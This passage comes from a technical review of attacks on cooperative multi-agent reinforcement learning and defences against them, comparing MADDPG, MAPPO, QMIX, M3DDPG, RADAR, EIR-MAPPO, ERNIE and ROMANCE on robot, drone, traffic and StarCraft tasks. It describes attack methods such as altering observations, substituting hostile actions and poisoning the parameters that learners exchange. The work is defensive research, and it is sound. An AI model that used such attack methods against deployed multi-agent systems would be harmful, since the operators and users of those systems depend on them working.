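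In six of the tasks, two simulated robot hands push a block, swing a cup or pass an object from palm to palm. In another six, small drones fly to their targets in formation or swap places without colliding. In the three traffic tasks, agents control the signals on a grid of 25 junctions or the speeds of vehicles in a convoy. In the three power-grid tasks, 6, 22 or 38 solar installations regulate the voltage of an electricity network.

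Six of the disturbances alter observations. They use three kinds of alteration: random noise, the change that most affects an agent's output at that moment, and changes chosen by an attacker that has learned to reduce the team's reward over the whole episode. Each kind affects either all agents, with a limit of 0.1, or a single agent, with a limit of 0.2.

Another six disturbances follow a similar pattern and interfere with actions. They sometimes replace an agent's action with a random one, one that looks harmful at that moment, or one chosen by a learned hostile policy. The probability of replacement is 0.1 when all agents are affected and 0.2 when only one is, although an appendix gives a probability of 1 when a learned policy controls a single agent. The last disturbance changes the environment itself, for instance the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and only the worst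 result from 50 trials counts.

Li and colleagues measured robustness, the expected reward during a disturbance, separately from resilience, the expected reward after it ends. Resilience tests start from the state the disturbance left behind. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In one drone task, altered observations left the drones near their targets but unable to hold their positions, yet they reached the targets normally once the alterations stopped. In another task, the drones coped with extra obstacles, but when the obstacles were back to normal and the drones had to start again close to the target, one accelerated too fast and overshot it.

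Across all the disturbances, the three algorithms did not differ significantly on either measure. But MADDPG did better when the disturbance affected actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better when it affected observations. The similar overall results therefore depend partly on the benchmark having six disturbances of each kind, since opposite strengths can cancel out. A benchmark with more observation attacks might have favoured MAPPO and HAPPO.

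The comparison is less even than it looks because all three algorithms started from largely the same default settings, which Li and colleagues chose with the help of published code for MAPPO and HAPPO. MADDPG may have done better with its own defaults.

The other problem is that the attacker chooses the "harmful" action differently depending on the algorithm. MADDPG has a critic that scores actions, so the attacker picks the action with the lowest score. MAPPO and HAPPO have no such critic, so the attacker picks the action the policy is least likely to take. For a drone's motor, that is the setting farthest from the usual one, which may do more or less damage than the action a critic scores lowest. This difference affects two of the six action disturbances.

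Teams that performed better under ordinary conditions also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Under action disturbances, the pattern became clear only after Li and colleagues excluded MADDPG, whose teams withstood interference with a single agent unusually well.

### Why the algorithms may have different strengths

Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength under action disturbances to its exploration noise. The policies of MAPPO and HAPPO become less random as training converges, whereas MADDPG keeps adding noise to its actions until training ends. This explanation is plausible because a team whose actions keep going slightly wrong during training visits the states that follow a wrong action and learns how to continue from them, and the agents keep what they learned after the noise is switched off.

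If the explanation is right, MADDPG teams that train with more noise should withstand action disturbances better, at least up to a point. Li and colleagues warn that a lot of noise can push a well-trained policy into bad situations. They varied the noise from 0.001 to 1, so their experiments could test this prediction. However, they report only the effect of noise across all the disturbances together, and that effect differed from task to task, so the explanation remains untested.

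Their explanation for the other difference is less convincing. They say MAPPO and HAPPO cope better with altered observations because a centralised critic makes learning more efficient and more robust to noisy observations. But MADDPG also has a centralised critic, so the critic alone cannot explain the difference.

The algorithms also differ in what their critics estimate and in whether their actors output probabilities or a single action, and either difference might matter. To find out which does, researchers would have to change these features one at a time, as with the mixer and the critic in the StarCraft comparison.

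### Robust to what?

Li and colleagues also asked whether teams that withstand one disturbance tend to withstand the others. They calculated the correlation between results for every pair of disturbances and found significantly lower correlations between disturbances of different types (observation, action and environment) than between those of the same type. They call the three types uncorrelated, but their test does not show that the correlations between types are zero.

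They draw the same conclusion about the number of agents affected. A team that withstands a small disturbance to all its agents may fail when a large one affects a single agent. The evidence for this is weaker. The test gives p < 0.05 but treats 144 correlations as separate observations, although the 12 observation and action disturbances form only 66 pairs. Counting pairs more than once makes a result look more certain than it is, and a borderline result might not remain significant once this is corrected. The test for types of disturbance seems to have the same problem, since it uses 156 correlations when 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. But its result is much stronger (p < 0.001), so it is more likely to hold.

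Two existing defences fit these findings. Li and colleagues point out that EIR-MAPPO, which trains agents to withstand wrong actions, leaves them vulnerable to altered observations. M3DDPG trains agents against small disturbances that affect the whole team, but they fail when a large one affects a single agent.

Which algorithm is most robust therefore depends on the disturbance. An operator has some reason to prefer MAPPO or HAPPO to MADDPG if they expect faulty sensors, and to prefer MADDPG if they expect faulty motors. Li and colleagues give this advice for choosing an algorithm, but their comparison does not show which defence to add to the chosen algorithm.

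### Settings can matter more than the algorithm

In the 9 tasks where settings had more influence than the algorithm, a comparison between two algorithms may mostly reflect their settings. Li and colleagues varied 15 settings, one at a time. On the most sensitive tasks, changing one setting altered ordinary performance by up to 190% and robustness by up to 1,123%.

These percentages give the change in reward relative to how much a team improves by training with default settings. Where that improvement is small, even a small change becomes a large percentage, so the extreme figures should not be taken as typical. To find settings that help in general, Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values and gave each task equal weight.

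Three changes helped on average. One gave the critic a higher learning rate than the actor, which lets the critic's estimates settle while the policy changes slowly. Another replaced ReLU, a common neural network function that turns negative inputs into zero, with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of a negative input through. Li and colleagues suggest that ReLU units that output zero during training can suddenly become active when a disturbance produces unfamiliar inputs.

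The third was early stopping, which keeps the best version of a team from any point in training instead of the last one. It raised robustness by 13.62% on average, ordinary performance by 2.85% and resilience by 2.48%. However, Li and colleagues defined the best version as the one with the highest combined score for performance, robustness and resilience, so it could not score lower overall than the last version. An operator who doesn't know which disturbances to expect cannot choose a version this way.

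Three common practices did harm on average: generalised advantage estimation (GAE), PopArt and parameter sharing. GAE combines the rewards that followed an action with the critic's predictions to estimate how much better the action turned out than expected. PopArt rescales the values that the critic learns to predict. The paper lists parameter sharing as a setting for all three algorithms, but according to an appendix, HAPPO does not support it, so the finding about sharing applies most clearly to MADDPG and MAPPO.

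Whether GAE and sharing help depends strongly on the environment. Li and colleagues tested this with MAPPO on other common benchmarks, including Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls one or more joints of the same simulated robot. The table gives average rewards over five seeds (higher is better).

| Task | Default, with GAE and sharing | Without GAE | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −11.48 | −11.39 | −11.40 |
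| StarCraft, 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 25.21 |
| MuJoCo, Ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 17,261 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 28,280 |

These results are for ordinary performance, but they show why a setting that helps in one environment may not help in another. Removing GAE cut the HalfCheetah team's reward by about two thirds but made almost no difference in StarCraft. Li and colleagues suspect that GAE works well in MuJoCo because rewards there are frequent and predictable. In the robot-hand tasks, rewards are more erratic, so errors in the critic's predictions may build up.

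Removing policy sharing hurt the StarCraft teams and helped the MuJoCo teams. On the StarCraft map 3m, the agents are three identical Marines that can use the same policy, whereas the joints of a MuJoCo robot have different jobs. In the main study, sharing was also useful in the traffic tasks, where the agents are similar, but less useful in tasks where they need different strategies. Li and colleagues add that a shared policy may be easier to attack because it assumes that the other agents behave the same way.

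Increasing exploration improved performance, robustness and resilience for MAPPO and HAPPO, but had mixed effects for MADDPG. MAPPO and HAPPO receive a bonus for random behaviour, but their policies can still become fairly predictable if that earns more reward, whereas MADDPG's noise stays the same size however good the policy becomes. Of all the results on settings, this one most clearly supports the claim that some settings need retuning for each algorithm. However, exploration is a setting of the learning algorithms themselves, and the settings of a defence could behave differently.

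Settings also affect one another. Li and colleagues chose the best combination for each task and estimated how much each change contributed to it. Turning off PopArt and raising the critic's learning rate still helped. Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE had each helped on their own but made slightly negative contributions in combination, although the paper's summary still recommends them. Giving less weight to distant rewards also helped for episodes of 80 or 200 steps, as in the robot-hand and power-grid tasks.

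Besides the 34.78% gain in robustness, the best combinations raised ordinary performance by 52.60% on average and resilience by 60.34%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings for each task using the same three measures they report.

### What the ERNIE figures measure

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with ERNIE, a defence based on adversarial regularisation. They trained ERNIE with all three algorithms, first using the default settings and then the best settings they had found for undefended teams. With the better settings, ordinary performance rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%.

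Both groups of teams used ERNIE and differed only in their settings, so these figures measure the effect of the settings rather than the benefit of ERNIE. Better settings also improve undefended teams, so a defence that did nothing could produce a similar result. Measuring what ERNIE adds would require comparing teams with and without it under equally good settings, separately for each algorithm.

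Li and colleagues tuned the settings without ERNIE, and the settings still worked well once they added it, so much of the tuning could be done before choosing a defence.

### Value-based teams remain the gap

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to algorithms that train a separate policy. Most of their environments require continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, so they chose algorithms that can handle them. This excluded QMIX, VDN and QPLEX, which choose from a list of actions. The study's 82,620 experiments therefore do not show whether MAPPO's advantage over QMIX in the StarCraft tests was typical.

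*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) provides a small comparison that includes QMIX. Its Align attack makes the agents' observations disagree with one another. The attacker needs only those observations, not the outputs of the agents' networks, so the attack avoids one problem with the MARLSafe test, where the attacker used values for QMIX and logits for MAPPO.

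The result depended on the environment. On ten tasks in which agents collect food on a grid, QMIX and MAPPO teams lost almost the same share of their reward. On six StarCraft tasks, the attack tended to damage QMIX more than MAPPO, but only when the alterations were fairly large, so testing a single attack size can be misleading. The StarCraft result agrees in direction with MARLSafe. A third benchmark, in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, could not provide a comparison because QMIX performs poorly there even without an attack.

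However, Andam and colleagues did not use matching networks for the two algorithms. In the food-collecting tasks, all the QMIX agents had networks with memory, but only about half of the MAPPO teams did. Network sizes and learning rates also differed between the algorithms on many tasks. Memory can reduce the effect of a single false observation, so the differences in networks might have offset a difference between the algorithms, producing similar losses on these tasks. The QMIX teams' larger losses in StarCraft might also be partly due to their settings.

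There is reasonable evidence that QMIX teams are more vulnerable than MAPPO teams to altered observations in StarCraft, and that MADDPG has different strengths from MAPPO and HAPPO. But none of these experiments compares two defences on two algorithms. In the invented examples with defences D and E, their results would fill in only the row for undefended teams. Someone could use that row to choose a sturdier algorithm, but not to decide whether an existing QMIX team needs a different defence from a MAPPO team.

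## What ties some defences to a single algorithm?

Some defences contain a step that only certain learning algorithms can carry out. M3DDPG, RADAR and EIR-MAPPO all prepare a team for members that behave badly, but they extend MADDPG, VDN and MAPPO respectively. A designer could use one of these defences with another algorithm only if the step that needs the original algorithm can be replaced.

### Following the critic's slope

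In ordinary MADDPG, each agent i has a critic Q_i that scores the observations and actions of all the agents together. Training compares this score with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted score of the next step if everyone follows their current policy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, made the target more pessimistic. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, shifts every other agent's next action slightly in the direction that lowers agent i's score fastest:

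y = r_i + γ Q_i(x′, a′_1 + ε_1, …, a′_i, …, a′_N + ε_N)

ε_j = −α · g_j / ‖g_j‖, where g_j = ∂Q_i / ∂a′_j

Here y is the target, x′ contains the agents' next observations, a′_j is the action that agent j's policy would choose, and α sets the size of the shift. M3DDPG makes the same kind of shift when it improves the actor, so agent i learns what to do when the other agents' actions are slightly worse for it.

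Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.95 and the critic scores the planned next actions at 10. The only teammate applies a force, and each extra unit of force raises the score by 4. With α = 0.1, the shift reduces the force by 0.1, which lowers the score to about 9.6 and the target from 10.5 to about 10.12.

A full search for the worst combination of actions would take too long when actions are continuous. A single gradient step takes little computation, but it prepares the agents only for behaviour close to the other agents' current behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still do badly against drastically different opponents.

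The shortcut uses the critic's gradient with respect to the other agents' actions, so the critic must take those actions as input. MAPPO's critic estimates only the value of a state and therefore provides no such gradient. The actions must also be continuous, whereas StarCraft agents choose from discrete options, such as which enemy to attack.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four particle games in which a cooperating team faces an opponent. They froze each trained team and trained a new opponent to minimise its reward. The M3DDPG teams earned more reward than the MADDPG teams in all four games. M3DDPG had a small tuning advantage, because the researchers chose its α from three values and MADDPG is M3DDPG with α = 0. This probably doesn't explain why M3DDPG did better in every game.

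Littman introduced planning for the worst behaviour of others to multi-agent learning in 1994, before MADDPG, as minimax Q-learning. A version for QMIX might find the worst case more easily than M3DDPG does. Raising one agent's value never lowers QMIX's team value, so the team value is lowest when every teammate takes its own lowest-scoring action, and finding those actions requires no gradient. But this worst case would be much harsher than M3DDPG's small shift, so a designer would have to soften it, for instance by making teammates take their worst actions only occasionally.

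Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, needed a version of M3DDPG for discrete actions to compare with their own method. They kept MADDPG and shifted the action probabilities, instead of the actions, before passing them to the critic. They could not adapt M3DDPG directly to MAPPO because MAPPO's critic ignores actions.

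### A sum that works for any team size

M3DDPG treats all of an agent's teammates as hostile, although in practice any number of them might fail. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) instead varies the number of hostile agents during training. It trains two versions of every agent, a protagonist that does the task and an antagonist whose reward is the negative of the protagonists' reward. In each phase of training, the method draws a random share of antagonists, runs ten episodes and updates one of the two sides. For example, with eight agents and a share of 0.3, three antagonists play against five protagonists.

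This scheme, called randomised adversarial training, works with any learner that can handle a changing number of teammates. Independent actor-critic can, since each agent learns alone with its own critic, but it is then hard to work out which agents earned the shared reward. A critic for the whole team would help, but most such critics have a fixed number of inputs. A QMIX mixer built for eight agents would have three empty inputs if only five protagonists took part.

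RADAR, the full method, avoids this problem by using VDN's plain sum, which can have any number of terms:

Σ Q_i over the protagonists = expected value of (n/N) · G

G is the protagonists' discounted future reward, n is the number of protagonists and N is the number of all agents. The factor n/N keeps the average share of the sum per protagonist at G/N, however many take part. If G is 16 and there are eight agents, the sum should be 10 with five protagonists and 4 with two, so the average share is 2 either way. The antagonists have a separate sum because the two sides' values would cancel out in a shared one.

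Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in four settings, drawn from a predator-prey game and a simulated factory, with 4 to 16 agents. They measured the worst result across test teams that included unfamiliar cooperative or hostile agents. RADAR clearly did best in three settings, and undefended teams did about as well in the smallest predator-prey game. When the unfamiliar agents were cooperative, RADAR did slightly worse than the undefended algorithms in three settings and better in the 16-agent factory.

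The experiments also show that both parts of the method help. RADAR clearly outperformed randomised adversarial training with independent critics, so VDN's sum helped. In the sixteen-agent factory, when half the agents were hostile, that simpler combination beat value decomposition trained without antagonists. This shows that the training scheme also helped, and it can be used without VDN.

Phan and colleagues tested QMIX and COMA, an actor-critic algorithm with one critic for the whole team, but not with randomised adversarial training or any other defence. The hostile test agents also came from separate runs of RADAR's own training method, which may have favoured RADAR. The results show that VDN makes a defence of this kind easy to build, but not that the defence works best with VDN. Phan and colleagues left an extension to QMIX for future work. Feeding zeros into the mixer's empty inputs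 would be an obvious first attempt, although they point out that rescaling the reward is also harder when the mixer is not a simple sum.

### Guessing which teammate has failed

EIR-MAPPO, the method of Li, Guo and colleagues, aims to help agents work out who is faulty and keep cooperating with everyone else. It is based on a Bayesian game, in which players lack some information about each other and act on probabilities. At the start of each episode, each agent is randomly assigned to be cooperative or faulty. A hostile policy then chooses the faulty agent's actions, but the other agents do not know which agent it controls. Each agent forms a belief about who is faulty from what it has observed so far, and its policy takes this belief as an extra input.

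For example, suppose an agent initially gives a teammate a 12.5% chance of being faulty. The teammate then walks away from the battle, which a faulty agent would do 60% of the time and a cooperative one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is faulty rises to

(0.125 × 0.60) / (0.125 × 0.60 + 0.875 × 0.05) ≈ 63%

The agent should now rely on this teammate less. A policy without beliefs has to compromise between trusting and distrusting its teammates throughout the battle. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes on, the best policy with beliefs does at least as well against the worst-case attacker as the best policy without beliefs.

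The theory restricts the choice of algorithm, although the proof does not depend on MAPPO. A solution in which every agent acts deterministically may not exist, because an attacker can exploit predictable agents. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore advise against using MADDPG, even though it is technically possible. The same objection seems to apply to QMIX, whose trained agents always take the highest-scoring action. The paper suggests that the method would be easy to add to other actor-critic algorithms, such as HATRPO (a relative of HAPPO) and an independent version of PPO.

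The MAPPO version adds two networks. One estimates the belief, because an agent cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly without knowing its teammates' policies. It can be trained on correct labels, since the simulator records which agents are faulty. The other is the hostile policy, which learns by trial and error to reduce the team's reward. This policy does not need a critic that scores actions, so MAPPO training can include a worst-case teammate even though it cannot include M3DDPG's gradient step.

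Li, Guo and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO on a two-player matrix game, a food-collecting task and a StarCraft battle between four Marines, one of them hostile, and three enemies. They averaged the results over learned hostile policies, randomly acting teammates, altered observations, and hostile policies trained against other algorithms. EIR-MAPPO earned 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% more than the baselines on the three tasks, respectively. Against hostile policies trained to defeat it, it did about as well as a version told which agent was faulty.

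The most useful comparison is with EAR-MAPPO, the same method without beliefs. In StarCraft, its agents spread their fire over two enemies instead of concentrating on one. In one battle, two of them mistook the hostile Marine's advance for help and retreated, leaving a badly damaged teammate exposed.

Comparisons with M3DDPG are less informative because the learning algorithm changes along with the defence. According to the main text, all methods used the same code, network structure and settings, but the appendix lists different code and network sizes for MADDPG and M3DDPG. Li, Guo and colleagues tested their method only on MAPPO, so they have not shown how well it works with other actor-critic algorithms.

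### Four single-agent defences on QMIX

Guo and colleagues did the opposite, applying four defences from single-agent learning to QMIX. One was the penalty on changes in an agent's preferred action. The other three each trained the team against a different attacker.

The simplest attacker applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to each agent's network with little adaptation. Guo and colleagues measured harm with cross-entropy, a standard loss for networks that output probabilities.

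In the second method, ATLA, another network learns to produce the altered observations. QMIX cannot produce the continuous outputs this requires, so Guo and colleagues trained the attacker with MAPPO. In the third method, PA-AD, a "director" chooses a harmful action for each agent, and FGSM then looks for an altered observation that makes the agent take that action. The director chooses from a list of actions, so Guo and colleagues could use a second QMIX team for this role.

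They tested the teams on four StarCraft maps, attacking every agent at every time step. The table shows win rates under the PA-AD attack, which was generally the strongest. In the map names, the number before each letter is how many Marines (m), Stalkers (s) or Zealots (z) there are.

| Training | 2m against 1z | 3m | 3s against 3z | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
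| FGSM attacks | 85% | 77% | 84% | 94% |
| Penalty | 77% | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| ATLA attacks | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| PA-AD attacks | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97% |

The teams trained with PA-AD won most often on every map. They had an advantage because they had trained against the same kind of attack. But they also won at least 95% of their games under FGSM attacks, nearly as many as the teams trained against FGSM, and every game without an attack. The penalty was less reliable. On 3m, the team trained with it won only 34% of its games without an attack.

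ATLA's failure is probably due more to the size of the attacker's task than to QMIX. If each observation on 2s3z contains 96 numbers, as in the earlier attack by Lin and colleagues, ATLA has to choose 480 numbers at every step, while PA-AD's director chooses only five actions, each from a list of eleven. Guo and colleagues also report that ATLA's training became unstable. On three of the four maps, even undefended teams won between 74% and 90% of their games against an ATLA attacker, so ATLA probably trained its teams against a weak opponent.

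Three of the four defences therefore worked on QMIX after fairly modest changes, which is evidence against the view that a defence must be designed for the algorithm it protects. However, Guo and colleagues left other multi-agent algorithms to future work, so their results do not show whether PA-AD would also come first on MAPPO. This seems possible, since PA-AD needs only a trainable director and access to the agents' networks.

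### Learners that exchange what they learn

The strongest case for tailoring comes from systems that have no central training. In consensus-based actor-critic learning, each agent sees the state of the whole system and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The agents want to maximise their average reward without revealing their individual rewards. Each therefore keeps its own critic and its own estimate of the average reward. It updates them using its own reward, sends the new parameters to its neighbours, and then averages the parameters it has received with its own. For the critic's parameters v, the two steps are

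ṽ_i = v_i + α δ_i ∇V(s; v_i)

new v_i = Σ_j c_ij ṽ_j

Here δ_i is the error in agent i's prediction, α is now the size of the learning step, and the weights c_ij add up to 1. Repeated averaging spreads information about the rewards through the network.

It also lets one agent control what the others learn. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study an attacker that keeps sending its own parameters but ignores everyone else's. They prove that when the critics are weighted sums of fixed features, the other agents' parameters converge to the attacker's. The whole network then learns to maximise the attacker's reward.

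Suppose three honest agents hold the value 0, an attacker always sends 10, and each honest agent averages all four values with equal weight in every round. If we ignore the honest agents' own learning, their value rises to 2.5 after one round, 4.4 after two and 9.4 after ten. Learning from their own rewards pulls their values back, but the learning steps shrink over time while the averaging weights stay the same.

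A common remedy is to discard extreme values before averaging. To tolerate up to H corrupt neighbours, an agent drops the H highest and H lowest values of each parameter. Suppose the honest values are 4, 5 and 6, the attacker sends 100, and H = 1. The ordinary average is 28.75, but dropping 4 and 100 brings it down to 5.5. Whatever the attacker sends, the result stays between 4 and 6.

This protection can fail when a prediction depends on several parameters, as Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, point out. In the invented example below, the prediction for the current state is the sum of two parameters:

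| | First parameter | Second parameter | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Honest agent B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Honest agent C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Attacker | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Trimmed average of each parameter | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

All the honest agents predict 4, but trimming each parameter separately gives a prediction of 5. Similarly, in a simulation by Figura, Lin and colleagues, three honest agents received rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state, but the attacker's messages led them to estimate an average above 3.

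Their solution is to reduce each neighbour's message to a single number before trimming. This number measures how far the message would move the agent's own prediction for the current state. In the table, the honest agents' messages would not move the prediction, while the attacker's would raise it by 6. Trimming removes the attacker's message, so the prediction stays at 4.

Figura, Lin and colleagues prove that honest agents using this rule end up close to a locally best policy. The proof allows at most H corrupt agents, whose behaviour must eventually settle down. It also requires a network so well connected that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group includes an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Tolerating one corrupt agent therefore takes at least five agents, even if all of them communicate directly. The rule protects only the exchange of information,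 so a corrupt agent can still act badly in the environment, and the honest agents learn to do as well as they can despite it.

The proof does not cover neural networks. For these, Figura, Lin and colleagues use the single-number method only in the output layer and trim each parameter separately in the other layers, so some of the weakness shown in the table may remain.

This defence replaces a step in the learning rule, and QMIX and MAPPO have no such step. But the defence depends on the learners exchanging parameters, not on their using actor-critic learning. Figura, Lin and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues that applies trimmed averaging to decentralised Q-learning, a value-based method.

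A defence can also protect the exchange without changing how the learners average. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) considers learners that combine their policy parameters while one of them tries to push the result away from the group's goal. Its defence, ComA-FedRL, identifies probable adversaries and adjusts how often each learner communicates. It greatly reduced the attacker's effect, although early in training it misidentified an honest learner as a probable adversary and later corrected the error.

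## Do training methods offered as general work on several algorithms?

Some training methods are said to fit many learning algorithms, for one of two reasons. ERNIE adds a penalty to each agent's own network, and every algorithm discussed so far trains such a network. ROMANCE, WALL and IBAL instead attack the team during training without changing its learning rule.

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces ROMANCE, considers training a team against an attacker that sometimes forces an agent to take a different action. It proves that if the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which some actions don't have their usual results. Any algorithm that can train a team can therefore train on this problem without modification. However, the proof doesn't show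 how well the algorithm will learn. It also takes the attacker as given, and designers often build the attacker from values that only some algorithms learn.

### ERNIE's penalty

ERNIE, the regularisation method that Li and colleagues used in their study of settings, comes from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. Its penalty for agent k is

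R(o_k) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} D(π_k(o_k + δ), π_k(o_k))

Here δ is a change to the agent's observation o_k, ε limits its size, and D measures the difference between the network's two outputs. Training minimises the algorithm's usual loss plus λ times the sum of the agents' penalties.

Bukharin and colleagues justify this with a theorem that holds for any policy, however the agents learned it. Suppose an alteration of size ε changes the action probabilities by at most Lε in total. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, the expected return then changes by at most

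2Lε / (1 − γ)²

The theorem also covers teams, because a team can be treated as one agent with a joint observation and joint action. Its bound is loose, like that of Zhang and colleagues. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only if the probabilities change by less than 0.01 in total.

To use ERNIE with another algorithm, a designer has to choose a suitable D. Bukharin and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities for MAPPO. They use an ordinary distance between the two outputs for MADDPG, which outputs a single action, and for value-based agents, which output scores.

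Using a plain distance for value-based agents is questionable, because it also penalises score changes that leave the best action the same. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues wrote for DQN avoids this. The theorem also fits value-based agents less well. They normally take the highest-scoring action, which can switch after a tiny change in the scores, so smooth scores don't guarantee smooth behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues point out that converting the scores into probabilities would solve this, but value-based agents don't normally do that.

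### A leader and a follower

Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so ERNIE approximates it with a few gradient steps. Ordinary adversarial training would then treat δ as fixed while adjusting the policy. Bukharin and colleagues found this unstable because a small change in δ can cause a large change in the policy.

They therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how the follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the alteration is the follower. Each update takes into account how a change in the policy would change the alteration:

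dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (∂R/∂δ) · (∂δ/∂θ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term.

For example, suppose an agent's action is θ times its observation, with θ = 1, and the penalty is the squared change in the action when an attacker alters the observation. The attacker starts with an alteration of 0.1 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which increases it to 0.2. Ordinary training treats the 0.2 as fixed, which gives a slope of 0.08 for the penalty with respect to θ. But the attacker's step also depends on θ, since a smaller θ would have led to a smaller alteration. This adds another 0.08, so ordinary training captures only half of the true slope of 0.16.

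The extra computation is modest. In cooperative navigation, 50 episodes took 1.1 seconds with MADDPG, 1.8 with ERNIE added and 3.3 with M3DDPG.

None of this depends on the learning algorithm, but an extension called ERNIE-A does. It protects against agents that act badly, by penalising changes in the team's value when up to K agents change their actions:

R_A(s, a) = max_{a′ differs from a for at most K agents} (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))²

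ERNIE-A requires a critic that scores joint actions. MADDPG and COMA already have one, but using ERNIE-A with MAPPO would mean training an additional critic.

### One traffic task, two families

Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE with five learning algorithms: MADDPG, a version of MADDPG for large groups, MAPPO, COMA and QCOMBO. In QCOMBO, each agent learns its own action values, and a separate network learns the value of joint actions. A penalty keeps this joint value close to the sum of the individual values, so QCOMBO resembles VDN.

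The first results favour the claim of generality. In four particle tasks with noisy observations, MADDPG teams with ERNIE did at least as well as those without it. The version for large groups replaces an agent's view of every other agent with a summary of the group, so Bukharin and colleagues rewrote the penalty to alter that summary. This version helped in cooperative navigation with up to 30 agents. ERNIE also helped two drones trained with MAPPO follow a leader despite noise.

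But each of these algorithms had its own task, except QCOMBO and COMA, which both controlled traffic lights. The results for the others can't show whether ERNIE helps one algorithm more than another. QCOMBO is value-based and COMA is actor-critic, so the traffic light task compares an algorithm from each family.

In both cases, four agents learned to control a two-by-two grid of junctions. Bukharin and colleagues then copied these agents to fill larger grids. The table shows the average rewards on the larger grids, with and without the leader–follower step. Rewards closer to zero are better.

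| | QCOMBO, 4×4 | QCOMBO, 6×6 | COMA, 4×4 | COMA, 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −402 | −321 | −384 | −331 |
| Penalty, ordinary training | −221 | −213 | −369 | −319 |
| Penalty, leader–follower training | −217 | −153 | −394 | −337 |

Full ERNIE, with leader–follower training, improved QCOMBO's reward by 184 on the smaller grid and 168 on the larger one. It lowered COMA's reward slightly, by 10 and 7. Bukharin and colleagues write that ERNIE outperformed the baseline on the larger networks, but for COMA this is true only of the version with ordinary training.

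The ranking of the two versions also reverses on the 6×6 grid, where leader–follower training is better by 61 with QCOMBO but worse by 18 with COMA. The standard deviations for these four results range from about 4 to 14 over five runs, so neither difference looks like chance. This meets the test for a reversal set out earlier and gives practitioners a reason to choose the version by algorithm.

However, this reversal concerns only two versions of one defence, on one task, when the road network changes and nobody is attacking. Bukharin and colleagues searched for good penalty weights, but they don't report giving each version the same number of trials with each algorithm, so uneven tuning could have produced part of the difference. They also report that teams trained with ERNIE outperformed undefended teams in an irregular road network from Atlanta, so COMA's poor results on the larger grids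 may not apply to other networks.

When the grid stayed the same and something else changed, ERNIE did help COMA, and the two versions performed about equally well:

| COMA on the 2×2 grid | No penalty | Full ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | −94 | −78 |
| Small observation noise | −108 | −86 |
| Large observation noise | −113 | −102 |
| Faster cars | −108 | −92 |

The ERNIE team was already 16 points better than the undefended team in training conditions. Relative to their own scores in those conditions, the ERNIE team lost 8 points under small noise and the undefended team lost 14. Under large noise, however, the ERNIE team lost 24 and the undefended team lost 19. With faster cars, the two lost about the same. Much of ERNIE's benefit for COMA therefore came from controlling traffic better in training conditions, and the penalty reduced sensitivity only when the noise was small.

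### ROMANCE breeds its attackers

At each step, an attacker in ROMANCE decides which agent to attack, if any. The victim must then take the action its own network gives the lowest value. The attacker has a limited number of attacks per battle, for example eight on 2s3z. To stop it from using them up at the start, Yuan and colleagues penalise attackers that attack too readily.

A team that trains against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker, so ROMANCE trains several at once. It rewards the attackers for harming the team and for choosing different victims from one another in the same situation. It also keeps an archive of attackers, which evolves over many generations. In each generation, ROMANCE selects attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage, and trains them further. A new attacker joins the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most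 similar one already there. Otherwise, ROMANCE keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest attacker is removed. The team trains in alternation with the attackers, which reduces the risk that it forgets how to handle earlier ones.

Yuan and colleagues built ROMANCE on QMIX and tested it on six StarCraft maps against attackers from separate runs of EGA, the evolutionary method that also generates its training attackers. The undefended teams won 32% of their games on average, and the ROMANCE teams won 83%. The closest alternative, RAP, won 70%. It also trains the team against several attackers, but without ROMANCE's archive of attackers or its reward for attackers that differ from each other.

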